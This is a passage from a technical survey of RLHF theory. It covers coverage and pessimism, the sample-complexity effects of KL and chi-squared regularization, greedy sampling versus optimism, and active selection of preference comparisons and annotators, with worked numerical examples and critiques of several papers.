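The pessimistic learner does at least as well as the best trade-off between value and coverage. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, suppose the true rewards of B and C equal their estimates of 0.5 and 0.7. Applied to C, the theorem only bounds the loss by 0.89, which is useless. Applied to B, it guarantees a reward of at least 0.40, so the loss relative to C is at most 0.30. The learner picks B, which gives a loss of 0.2 relative to C.

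If C were worth 1.15, which is within the confidence set, the learner would still pick B and lose 0.65. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a general consequence of pessimism, since the learner avoids actions with little data even if their true value is high. No method can reliably avoid this kind of loss, because the same data are compatible with C being worth only 0.25.

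Even with good coverage, the theorem's own radius may give a weak guarantee. With 4,096 features, rewards between 0 and 1, $\delta=0.05$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the radius is about 325. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 against a policy with $\|\psi(\pi)\|=1$, the learner then needs a width of 0.00015. That takes about 42 million comparisons, even if every feature difference has length 1 and lies along $\psi(\pi)$. Meta had about 2.9 million comparisons for LLaMA 2. If $v$ is set to the reference policy's average features, a pessimistic learner with a radius this large may hardly move from the reference policy.

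Jiang and Xie note that in industrial applications of contextual bandits, developers often have the system choose uniformly at random a small fraction of the time so that the data cover every action. This doesn't work for language models, because almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. Improving coverage for language models depends on choosing which plausible responses people compare.

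## How much does staying close to the reference policy help on its own?

Adding a KL penalty to the objective does not improve Xiong and colleagues' guarantee for a pessimistic policy. Yet most training methods rely on that penalty and never compute a confidence set. Since 2024, theorists have shown that the penalty does speed up learning, at least if we judge a policy by its reward minus the penalty. With the penalty, the optimal policy changes only gradually with errors in the estimated reward, so the loss from those errors scales with their square.

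### Why the loss is quadratic

Let $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ be the reward error. Solving the Gibbs formula for the true reward and substituting it into the objective gives an exact expression for the loss:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

The trained policy $\hat\pi$ is the best policy $\pi^*$ reweighted by $\exp(\eta\Delta)$. To see how far this moves it, let $\pi_s$ be the Gibbs policy for the reward $r^*+s\Delta$, which runs from $\pi^*$ at $s=0$ to $\hat\pi$ at $s=1$. Then

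$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\eta\int_0^1 s\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_s}\Delta(x,a)\big]\,ds.$$

The variance is quadratic in $\Delta$ and is unchanged by a constant shift in the reward, which comparison data cannot detect. It is also at most a quarter of the squared range, where the range is the largest error on a prompt minus the smallest. The loss is therefore at most $\eta/8$ times the average squared range. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) also derive this bound in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. Without a penalty, a small error can make the learner switch entirely to a worse response, and the loss can be as large as the range. The range also bounds the loss with a penalty, so the table gives the smaller of the two bounds.

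| Range of the reward error | Largest loss, no penalty | η = 50 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

The quadratic bound helps only once the range is below $8/\eta$, so a weak penalty pays off late.

With enough coverage, the average squared error of the reward estimate falls like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Getting the loss below $\varepsilon$ then takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons if the loss is proportional to the error, and about $\eta/\varepsilon$ if it is quadratic in the error. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=5$, that is 10,000 comparisons versus 500, ignoring constants and coverage.

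Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove the faster rate. They trace the slower one to the way earlier proofs, including that of Xiong and colleagues, used the decomposition of the loss. Its two reward errors add up to

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\Delta].$$

The earlier proofs bounded each average separately. But the two policies differ only because of $\Delta$, so when $\Delta$ is small they produce nearly the same responses and the averages almost cancel.

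### Covering every policy, then only the best one

The quadratic formula averages the squared error over $\pi_s$, a policy between the best one and the trained one. This policy depends on the labels, so Zhao, Ye and colleagues assume all-policy coverage. Their coefficient $D^2$ compares the squared disagreement two candidate rewards can have on any one response with their average squared disagreement under the reference policy. For linear rewards, $D^2$ is at most $n$ times the largest squared width.

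The learner then collects data in two stages. The first uses about $\eta^2D^2$ labels on responses from the reference policy to bring the reward error below $1/\eta$ everywhere. All the relevant Gibbs policies are then within a factor of $e^4$ of each other, so the learner trains an intermediate policy and collects about $\eta/\varepsilon$ further labels on its responses. With $\eta=5$, $D^2=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the stages need 2,500 and 5,000 labels, up to constants and a factor for the size of the reward class. If all the labels came from the reference policy, the requirement would be $\eta D^2/\varepsilon=500{,}000$, because the coverage factor $D^2$ would multiply all of it. Comparison data add the usual exponential factor from the logistic curve.

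Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least about $\min(\eta/\varepsilon,\,1/\varepsilon^2)$ labels on some problem. The fast rate therefore disappears when $\eta$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon$.

With a fixed dataset, pessimism again reduces the requirement to single-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, penalise each response as Xiong and colleagues do in Option II, so with high probability $\Delta\le0$ for every response. As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, $\pi_s$ moves probability away from the responses whose rewards are most underestimated, which are also those with the largest squared errors. Their proof takes one derivative, with all averages under $\pi_s$ for a given prompt:

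$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb E[\Delta^2]=\eta\Big(\mathbb E[\Delta^3]-\mathbb E[\Delta^2]\,\mathbb E[\Delta]\Big)\le0.$$

The bracket is the covariance of $\Delta$ and $\Delta^2$, which cannot be positive when $\Delta$ is never positive. The average squared error is therefore largest at $s=0$, where $\pi_s$ is the best policy, and

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\Delta^2].$$

This bound involves only the best policy's responses, and the number of labels is again of order $1/\varepsilon$. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove this for directly observed rewards and extend it to comparisons.

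Their lower bound multiplies $\min(\eta/\varepsilon,\,1/\varepsilon^2)$ by a coverage coefficient $C^*$, the largest ratio between the probabilities that the best policy and the reference policy give to the same response. The upper bound defines coverage through the reward class instead, so the two bounds do not match exactly. In both, poor coverage of the best policy multiplies the amount of data needed.

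### Greedy sampling

Pessimistic and optimistic learners both need to compute an uncertainty for each response. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can learn efficiently without doing so. Greedy sampling fits a reward to the data so far and draws responses from its Gibbs policy, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. It keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy might give, unlike the greedy learners in earlier sections, which pick the top-scoring response.

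If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Data from the reference policy therefore cover every policy the learner could learn, to within a factor of $e^\eta$.

Wang and colleagues give a short proof for online learning. Suppose the learner observes noisy rewards between 0 and 1, and the true reward is one of $N$ candidates. On round $t$ it fits $\hat r_t$ by least squares and draws a response from the Gibbs policy $\pi_t$. By the quadratic formula, the loss on that round is at most $\eta S_t$, where

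$$S_t=\mathbb E_{\pi'_t}\big[(\hat r_t-r^*)^2\big]$$

and $\pi'_t$ is again a policy between the best one and the current one. A concentration inequality controls the error of $\hat r_t$ under the policies that produced the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all rounds up to $T$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\big[(\hat r_t-r^*)^2\big]\le72\log\frac{2NT^3}\delta.$$

The remaining step is to get from the old policies to $\pi'_t$. All of them are Gibbs policies, so $\pi'_t$ gives no response more than $e^{2\eta}$ times the probability that $\pi_i$ gives it. Hence $S_t$ is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the error under $\pi_i$, for every earlier round $i$. Averaging over those rounds gives

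$$S_t\le\frac{e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\cdot72\log\frac{2NT^3}\delta.$$

Since $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{T-1}\le1+\log T$, the total regret is at most

$$\eta+72\,\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,(1+\log T)\,\log\frac{2NT^3}\delta.$$

The proof uses no confidence widths, determinant or elliptical potential. Analyses of optimistic learners use the potential lemma because such a learner may move to responses unlike any it has tried, and the lemma limits how often its reward estimates can be far off when it does. A greedy sampler has some chance of drawing any response in every round, so each round of data reduces the error on every response it might give later.

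The regret bound of Wu and colleagues also contained the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner can still mispredict rewards from a given class. Wang and colleagues remove it but keep the exponential factor. Their result for Bradley-Terry comparisons has the same order, with one response of each pair drawn from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential constants are necessary. The lower bound of Zhao, Ji and colleagues partly answers this for fixed datasets. It allows $C^*$ to be as large as $e^{\eta/4}$, so on some problems the number of labels that any offline method needs grows exponentially with $\eta$.

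### When is greedy sampling better than optimism?

Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with an optimistic algorithm called K-UCB. Up to logarithms, the regret of K-UCB is at most

$$\min\big\{\eta d,\ \sqrt{dT}\big\},$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension. There is no exponential factor, and for very large $\eta$ the bound levels off at the usual rate for bandits without a penalty. Greedy sampling has the smaller bound when $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is below $d$, ignoring constants. The table uses $T=5{,}000$. Its last column is the most that a Gibbs policy can add to the average reward of the reference policy when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

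| η | $e^{2\eta}$ | Greedy bound is smaller if $d$ exceeds | Largest possible gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 403 | 3,400 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 485 million | 4.1 billion | 0.99 |

The greedy bound is attractive at $\eta=0.5$, where the policy can hardly improve on the reference policy, but useless at $\eta=10$, where the policy can improve a great deal. Each round adds at most 1 to this version of the eluder dimension, so $d$ never exceeds $T$, and the greedy bound could be smaller than the other bound only after about 11 billion rounds.

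Language models are often trained well past the strongly regularised range. With rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\eta$. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-60,000 sampling, which has a KL divergence of about 10. A Gibbs policy can reach that divergence only if $\eta$ is at least as large.

The theorem's constants are also large. Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with three prompts, three responses, five candidate rewards and 5,000 rounds. At $\eta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, their theorem limits total regret to about 28,700. But the quadratic formula alone limits the loss to 0.25 per round, or 1,250 in total, whatever the learner does. The theorem would give a tighter limit only after about 220,000 rounds.

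In the simulation, $\eta$ ranged from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than K-UCB for small and moderate $\eta$. As $\eta$ grew, the greedy policy became more concentrated and could get stuck on worse responses, and K-UCB overtook it. With only nine combinations of prompt and response, $d$ is at most about 75, so the bounds would put the switch no higher than $\eta\approx1.1$, near the bottom of the range. The bounds probably understate how well greedy sampling does. The simulation supports the direction of the trade-off, but a problem this small gives little idea of where the switch would occur for a language model.

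### Density ratios and long responses

The factors $e^{2\eta}$ and $C^*$ both come from density ratios, the ratios of response probabilities that importance sampling also uses. Unlike feature coverage, they give no credit for what one response reveals about another. One can measure density-ratio coverage by the largest ratio, as in $C^*$, or by the average ratio

$$A(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right],$$

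which is 1 when the policies agree.

Density ratios multiply across tokens, as in the earlier example of a 200-token response, while KL divergences add. Suppose each token independently contributes an average ratio of 1.02, giving a KL divergence of about 0.01 per token. After 200 tokens, the KL divergence is about 2 and $A(\pi)$ is about 52. After 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is about 10 and $A(\pi)$ is about 400 million.

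Length does not always have this effect. If the reward of a whole response lies between 0 and 1, an exact Gibbs policy has a ratio of at most $e^\eta$ at any length. The ratio also depends on the choice of comparator. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good. A comparator that gives only those, in their original proportions, has a ratio of 100 at any length. But a comparator that always gives the same good response has a ratio of 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference policy, and this probability typically shrinks exponentially as responses get longer.

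### Is the KL penalty too weak?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation. A policy can make a rare response thousands of times more likely with little increase in KL divergence, as long as the response remains fairly rare.

Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability one in a million. Every response has a true reward of 0, but the estimated reward is 1 for this response and 0 for all others. With $\eta=10$, the Gibbs policy multiplies this response's probability by about 22,000, to roughly 2%. Comparisons drawn from the reference policy would almost never include this response, so they would not expose the error.

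Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty increases linearly with the average ratio $A(\pi)$. In the same example, the probability rises by a factor of only about 9 under the mixed penalty. In general, the ratio can grow only in proportion to $\eta$ under the mixed penalty, but it can grow like $e^\eta$ under the KL penalty alone.

The chi-squared penalty suits this purpose because it bounds the reward error directly. Let $e_0$ be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward difference between two responses from the reference policy, and measure all rewards relative to the reference policy's average. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

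$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-r^*]\le e_0\sqrt{A(\pi)}\le\frac{A(\pi)}\eta+\frac{\eta\,e_0^2}4,$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{A(\pi)}\eta\;\le\;\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]+\frac{\eta\,e_0^2}4.$$

Apart from a term that is the same for every policy, the penalised estimate is a lower bound on the true reward. So maximising it is a form of pessimism, with no confidence set to compute. The usual argument for pessimism then limits the loss in true reward against any comparator $\pi$ to

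$$\frac{2A(\pi)}\eta+\frac{\eta\,e_0^2}2,$$

or $2e_0\sqrt{A(\pi)}$ with the best choice of $\eta$. Since $e_0^2$ falls like $1/n$, the learner needs about $A(\pi)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this order for a method they call χPO, again with an exponential factor for the range of rewards. It changes one line of DPO. DPO treats $\tfrac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward that a policy implies, up to a constant for each prompt, and χPO replaces this with

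$$\frac1\eta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right).$$

The logarithm comes from the KL part of the mixture. A pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the formula for the implied reward then fails.

The best $\eta$ depends on $A(\pi)$, which nobody knows for the policy developers hope to match. If they set $\eta$ without knowing $A(\pi)$, the bound grows in proportion to $A(\pi)$ instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues also concede that their technique cannot match the guarantees of some other methods, which are based on tighter measures of coverage that use the structure of the reward class.

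### Penalised value and true reward

The fast rates and the criticism of KL are compatible because they rest on different measures of success. Both papers led by Zhao, like Wang and colleagues, score a policy by its reward minus the KL penalty at a fixed $\eta$ and compare it with the policy that scores best. Huang and colleagues use the KL or chi-squared penalty only during training and score the policy by its true reward alone.

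A guarantee for penalised value does imply one for true reward, but a weaker one. For any comparator $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\;\le\;\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big)+\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big].$$

More data shrink the first term but not the second. If the comparator has a KL divergence of $K$, keeping the second term at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta\ge K/\varepsilon$. The fast rate $\eta/\varepsilon$ is then at least $K/\varepsilon^2$, so it loses its advantage over the slow rate. The problem is worse for greedy sampling, because its guarantee depends on $e^{2\eta}$. To come within 0.1 of a comparator with $K=5$, $\eta$ must be at least 50, which makes $e^{2\eta}$ at least about $3\times10^{43}$.

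The KL penalty can fail to prevent overoptimisation on a given dataset even when the rate is fast. In the example with five responses, the policy trained at $\eta=10$ on the plain estimate has a true reward of 0.37 and a penalised value of 0.26, while the reference policy scores 0.40 on both. The theorems describe how quickly such losses vanish as labels accumulate, and assume that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted.

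The same caution applies to results that favour the chi-squared penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that with this penalty a greedy learner needs only about $\eta/\varepsilon$ labels, with no coverage condition and no pessimism. In their experiments on simulated bandits, how well the reference policy covered the best responses affected the loss under the KL penalty, but hardly affected it under the chi-squared penalty once there were enough data. But each method's loss is measured against the best policy for its own penalised objective. The chi-squared penalty keeps both the trained policy and this target close to the reference policy, so coverage matters less partly because the target is less ambitious.

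Online learning can also be fast with other penalties. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that an optimistic learner's regret grows only logarithmically for a family of penalties that includes KL and the mixed chi-squared penalty, but not pure chi-squared. They again measure regret by each penalty's own objective.

Both penalties measure distance from the reference policy, so they protect against reward errors only if the comparisons come from that policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives all five responses equal probability, so no policy can have a density ratio above 5. Neither penalty treats the rarely compared fifth response as riskier than the others, although its confidence width would be large.

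## Which comparisons should people be asked to make next?

A KL penalty cannot make up for comparisons that left out the important responses. Developers who can still collect labels can ask people about those responses, but they have to decide which pairs to show.

### Two uncertain responses can make a useless pair

Because a comparison gives information only about a difference in reward, it matters how the two responses relate to each other.

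In the earlier example, annotators compared A with B 400 times and A with C four times. Suppose we add a response D with features $(0.1,\,1)$, almost the same as those of C. Measured against A, both C and D have a width of 0.447, so a learner that ranks individual responses by uncertainty would put them at the top and might ask annotators to compare them with each other. But the difference between them is $(0.1,\,0)$, which has a width of only 0.005. A thousand comparisons of C with D would leave the width of C against A at 0.447, while one more comparison of C with A would lower it to 0.408.

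Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give a similar example in which the two best responses are equally good and have nearly identical features. Asking people to compare these two teaches the learner very little. It is more useful to compare either one with a worse response that has different features.

### Choosing the widest pair

The simplest remedy is to score pairs instead of responses. The learner computes the width of every candidate pair under the current data matrix $V$, asks about the widest pair, adds that pair's outer product to $V$, and repeats. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of $V$ by one plus the squared width, so the widest pair also increases the determinant most. In the example with A, B and C, the learner asks about B against C, whose width of 0.45 is slightly larger than that of C against A.

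The widths do not depend on how people vote, so the learner can pick a whole batch of comparisons before anyone answers. Updating $V$ after each choice keeps it from filling the batch with near-copies of one pair.

If the pool of candidate pairs is fixed, the largest width in the pool can only shrink as $V$ grows, so its final value is no larger than the average over all rounds. By the elliptical potential lemma, once the largest width is below 1, its square after $T$ comparisons is at most

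$$\frac{2d}{T}\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

The rule ignores estimated rewards, so people may spend time judging two bad responses. Scheid and colleagues see no harm in that, because only the quality of the final choice matters and nobody has to use the bad responses.

### Fixing an optimal design in advance

One can also plan all the comparisons together. Scheid and colleagues do this for a pool of prompts with several responses each:

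1. Compute the feature difference of every pair of responses to the same prompt.
2. Find the proportions in which to ask about these differences so that the determinant of the resulting matrix is as large as possible. This is called a D-optimal design, and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm approximates it.
3. Ask about each difference in the chosen proportion, fit the reward once, and pick the response with the highest estimate for each prompt.

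By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the proportions that maximise the determinant also minimise the largest width in the pool. If $\lambda$ is negligible, $T$ comparisons in these proportions give a largest width of $\sqrt{d/T}$, apart from rounding, and no other choice of $T$ comparisons can make it smaller.

For A, B and C, the optimal design splits the comparisons equally among the three pairs. With 404 comparisons, this gives every pair a width of about 0.07, whereas the original 404 gave a width of 0.05 for A against B and about 0.45 for each of the two pairs involving C.

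In high dimensions, the optimal design gives a substantially better guarantee than the potential lemma. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the lemma bounds the typical width at about 0.5, while the optimal design guarantees a width of at most 0.2 for every pair in the pool. The design chooses pairs without using any labels, so the smaller confidence radius for fixed data also applies.

Picking the response with the highest estimated reward, without pessimism, is safe here because the design covers every response the learner can pick. The loss on any prompt is at most $\beta\sqrt{d/T}$, which is of order $d/(\gamma\sqrt T)$, where $\gamma$ is the curvature constant. Scheid and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. They also consider an offline plan more practical, because waiting for each label before choosing the next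 pair is hard. The guarantee covers only responses in the pool, and a policy trained on the fitted reward may produce responses outside it.

### Asking only when the width exceeds a threshold

When prompts arrive one at a time, the learner must decide whether each label is worth requesting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) proposes an algorithm called APPO for this. For each prompt, APPO draws one response at random and finds the response with the highest optimistic lead over it, meaning the estimated lead plus $\beta$ times the width. If the width of this pair is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, the learner uses the pair without requesting a label. Otherwise, it requests a label and updates both the estimate and the policy.

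Suppose that on every prompt, any response that isn't the best is worse than the best by at least $\Delta$. Ji and colleagues then bound the regret by order $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of questions by order $d^2/\Delta^2$, up to logarithms. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. They compare these bounds with those of an earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues, whose regret bound also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and whose bound on questions grows with the cube.

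If the learner does not ask for a comparison, the usual optimistic calculation limits its loss to $2\beta\Gamma$. When $\Gamma$ is chosen so that this bound is below $\Delta$, the learner must have picked the best response, because no response has a loss strictly between 0 and $\Delta$. If the learner does ask, the pair has a width above $\Gamma$, and the potential lemma limits how often that can happen.

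The proof in Ji and colleagues' appendix does not quite fit the February 2024 version of the algorithm. After a pair fails the width test, the learner replaces its first response with a new draw from the current policy, and people judge the new pair. The proof assumes that this pair is wide, but it may be narrow, or even the same response twice, and then the lemma no longer limits the number of questions. Asking about the pair that failed the test fixes this. The loss on each of those rounds is at most $2\beta$ times the width, as in a linear bandit, and summing it gives regret of the same order.

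Even a bound that does not grow with time can be large. With two features, rewards between 0 and 1, $\Delta=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and the radius for adaptive comparisons, the potential lemma gives a bound of about 14 million questions. The learner also has to know $\Delta$ to set the threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when $\Delta$ is unknown. For language models, $\Delta$ may be practically zero because two responses can be arbitrarily close in reward, so Scheid and colleagues avoid guarantees about finding the single best response.

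*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) applies active queries to reinforcement learning in an unknown environment. It proves that the learner needs human labels for only a small fraction of the samples it collects, and suggests that this may explain why a little feedback is enough in practice.

### Choosing annotators as well as pairs

Choosing comparisons by width treats every label as equally informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a label provides little information if it was easy to predict. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, account for this and also choose which annotator answers. They give each annotator a rationality parameter $b$ for each type of prompt, so that the first response wins with probability $\sigma(b\langle\theta^*,u\rangle)$. A larger $b$ means the annotator picks the better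 response more reliably.

At each step, their algorithm picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the estimated information matrix $H$, which weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic function. This comes down to maximising

$$b^2\,\sigma'\big(b\langle\hat\theta,u\rangle\big)\,\|u\|_{H^{-1}}^2.$$

Including the slope can reverse the order in which width alone would rank two pairs. With $b=1$, a pair with width 1 and a predicted reward difference of 5 scores 0.007, while a pair with width 0.2 and a predicted difference of 0.5 scores 0.009. Liu and colleagues criticise designs that leave the slope out, such as that of Scheid and colleagues, because these may not be optimal for the actual likelihood.

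By their Theorem 1, the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. For a predicted difference of 1, an annotator with $b=1$ contributes 0.20 times the squared width, one with $b=2.4$ contributes 0.44, and one with $b=5$ only 0.17. The most informative annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time. This is because a nearly perfect annotator reveals only which response is better, while a less reliable one's mistakes also give information about the size of the difference, provided the Bradley-Terry model describes those mistakes correctly.

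In a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, selecting pairs and annotators jointly gave an average estimation error of 1.25. Selecting only pairs gave 1.48, selecting only annotators 2.16, and random selection 3.30. The problem was hard for all four methods, since even the lowest average error exceeded the length of the true parameter vector, 1.12.

Choosing one question at a time took about 1,000 seconds per run, compared with 28 seconds for batches of 50. The batch version takes the highest-scoring candidates without updating the matrix between picks, so it can choose redundant pairs, but in this simulation the error rose only to 1.29.

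### How many labels do these methods save on language models?

Ji and colleagues adapted their method to DPO under the name ADPO. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and used a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. A language model has no fixed features from which to compute a width, so they used the size of the reward difference that the model implies. If it is below a threshold, ADPO asks for the label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (Their formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but their explanation and the number of queries fit this description.)

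They scored the models on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The last column averages the five tests other than TruthfulQA.

| Method | Labels | Average of six | TruthfulQA | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.68 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 62.04 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 62.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 61.87 |
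| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 61.70 |

ADPO scored 0.35 points above full DPO with about half the labels, but this is weak evidence for its way of selecting questions. Stopping DPO early gave almost the same score as full DPO, so the second half of the labels hardly mattered on these tests, however they were chosen. ADPO without pseudo-labels scored slightly below DPO with a similar number of labels. ADPO's whole advantage over full DPO comes from TruthfulQA, and it did worse on the average of the other five tests. Ji and colleagues report no error bars, and none of the tests measures whether people prefer the model's answers.

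The size of a predicted difference is also a poor substitute for width. In the example with A, B and C, the estimated leads over A are 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C. With a threshold of 0.6, ADPO would ask people to compare A and B again, though they have already done so 400 times, and would use its own prediction for A and C, which they have compared four times.

Liu and colleagues tested selection with a budget of 5,000 labels, using the 3,072 features in the last hidden layer of Gemma-7b-it. The comparisons came from PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating. They sorted annotators into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, estimated each group's rationality from preference data, and then treated these estimates as known. They used each fitted reward to choose among the two to four responses available for each prompt. The table shows the average human score of the chosen responses.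 APO, an earlier method by Das and colleagues, selects pairs by their uncertainty.

| What the method selects | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, ignoring the slope | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Pairs only, APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Joint selection came first in both columns, and Liu and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. It also beat random selection on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where it ranked 90.6% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for random selection. Selecting only pairs, the case most of the theory covers, never clearly beat random selection in the table and was sometimes much worse. Its results on RewardBench were mixed. The version that ignores the slope beat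 random selection on all three AlpacaEval sets, but APO did worse than random selection on all three.

The label budget may partly explain why selecting only pairs did not help more. If the differences in the pool span all 3,072 features and $\lambda$ is negligible, the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem implies that every design with 5,000 labels leaves some pair with a width of at least 0.78. Selecting pairs to learn about every direction equally may then use many labels on directions that hardly matter for choosing good responses.

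### One response from the current policy, one from the reference policy

Alternatively, the policy can determine which directions matter. Xiong and colleagues do this in their hybrid algorithm, Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF), which starts from an existing dataset and adds to it in batches. In each round, it fits the reward to all the labels so far and computes the Gibbs policy $\pi_t$ for this estimate. People then compare $m$ new pairs, each with one response from $\pi_t$ and one from the reference policy $\pi_0$.

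This pairing matches what the analysis needs. Let $\psi(\pi)$ be the average features of a policy minus those of $\pi_0$. The decomposition of the loss into two reward errors gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\le\beta\,\|\psi(\pi^*)\|_{V^{-1}}+\beta\,\|\psi(\pi_t)\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

The average feature difference in the new pairs is $\psi(\pi_t)$, so apart from sampling error, each batch multiplies the determinant of $V$ by at least $1+m\|\psi(\pi_t)\|_{V^{-1}}^2$. The determinant's growth is limited, so the learned policy's width cannot stay large on every round. If both responses came from $\pi_t$, their average difference would be zero, and the comparisons might contain no information about how $\pi_t$ differs from $\pi_0$.

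The term for the best policy is different, because GSHF adds no bonus for uncertainty and may never try the best policy's responses. It therefore needs an assumption that the existing dataset covers $\pi^*$ relative to $\pi_0$. Theorem 4.2 of Xiong and colleagues combines the two parts. In the notation used here, and up to constants, on at least one of the first $d\log(1+mTL^2/(d\lambda))$ or so rounds the loss is at most

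$$\beta\left(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\|\psi(\pi^*)\|_{V_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $V_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the data matrix of the existing dataset. New labels are certain to reduce only the first term. For greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues did without this coverage assumption, but their bound grows exponentially with $\eta$ instead.

The number of rounds can be impractically large. With 100 features, batches of 1,000 comparisons and $L=\lambda=1$, it is about 900, which would take more than 17 years at one batch a week. The number would be smaller if some features hardly varied, because that would lower the effective dimension.

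When there is no existing dataset, Xiong and colleagues recommend drawing one response from a policy close to the current Gibbs policy and the other from a policy that differs from the first. They cite a rough version of this by Hoang Tran, who used a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters to pick the best and worst of four responses for each comparison. The resulting language model reached the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Pairing the best response with the worst makes the two differ more, but if the winner is too obvious, the label again carries little information.

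### Sampling rules that keep asking the wrong question

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that the way three optimistic algorithms draw pairs can cause large losses for an exponentially long time. These algorithms, VPO, XPO and SELM, add a bonus to the training loss instead of computing a confidence set.

VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so VPO measures rewards relative to the average reward of a chosen calibration policy. Li and Yan's first example has three responses, with rewards of 1 for $a_0$ and 0 for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The reference policy gives all three equal probability, and the calibration policy gives $a_0$ a probability greater than one half.

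With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include $a_0$. The label then gives no information about how $a_0$ compares with the other two. Because the learner is optimistic relative to the calibration policy, it assumes that $a_0$ is as bad as possible and that at least one of the others is as good as possible. The next Gibbs policy therefore gives $a_0$ a probability of at most about $e^{-\eta M}$, where $M$ is the largest possible reward difference. So the next pair probably leaves out $a_0$ as well, and people keep comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$. If $\eta M\ge3$, VPO has at least a 16% chance of losing at least 0.5 on every round from the second up to round $e^{\eta M}/2$.

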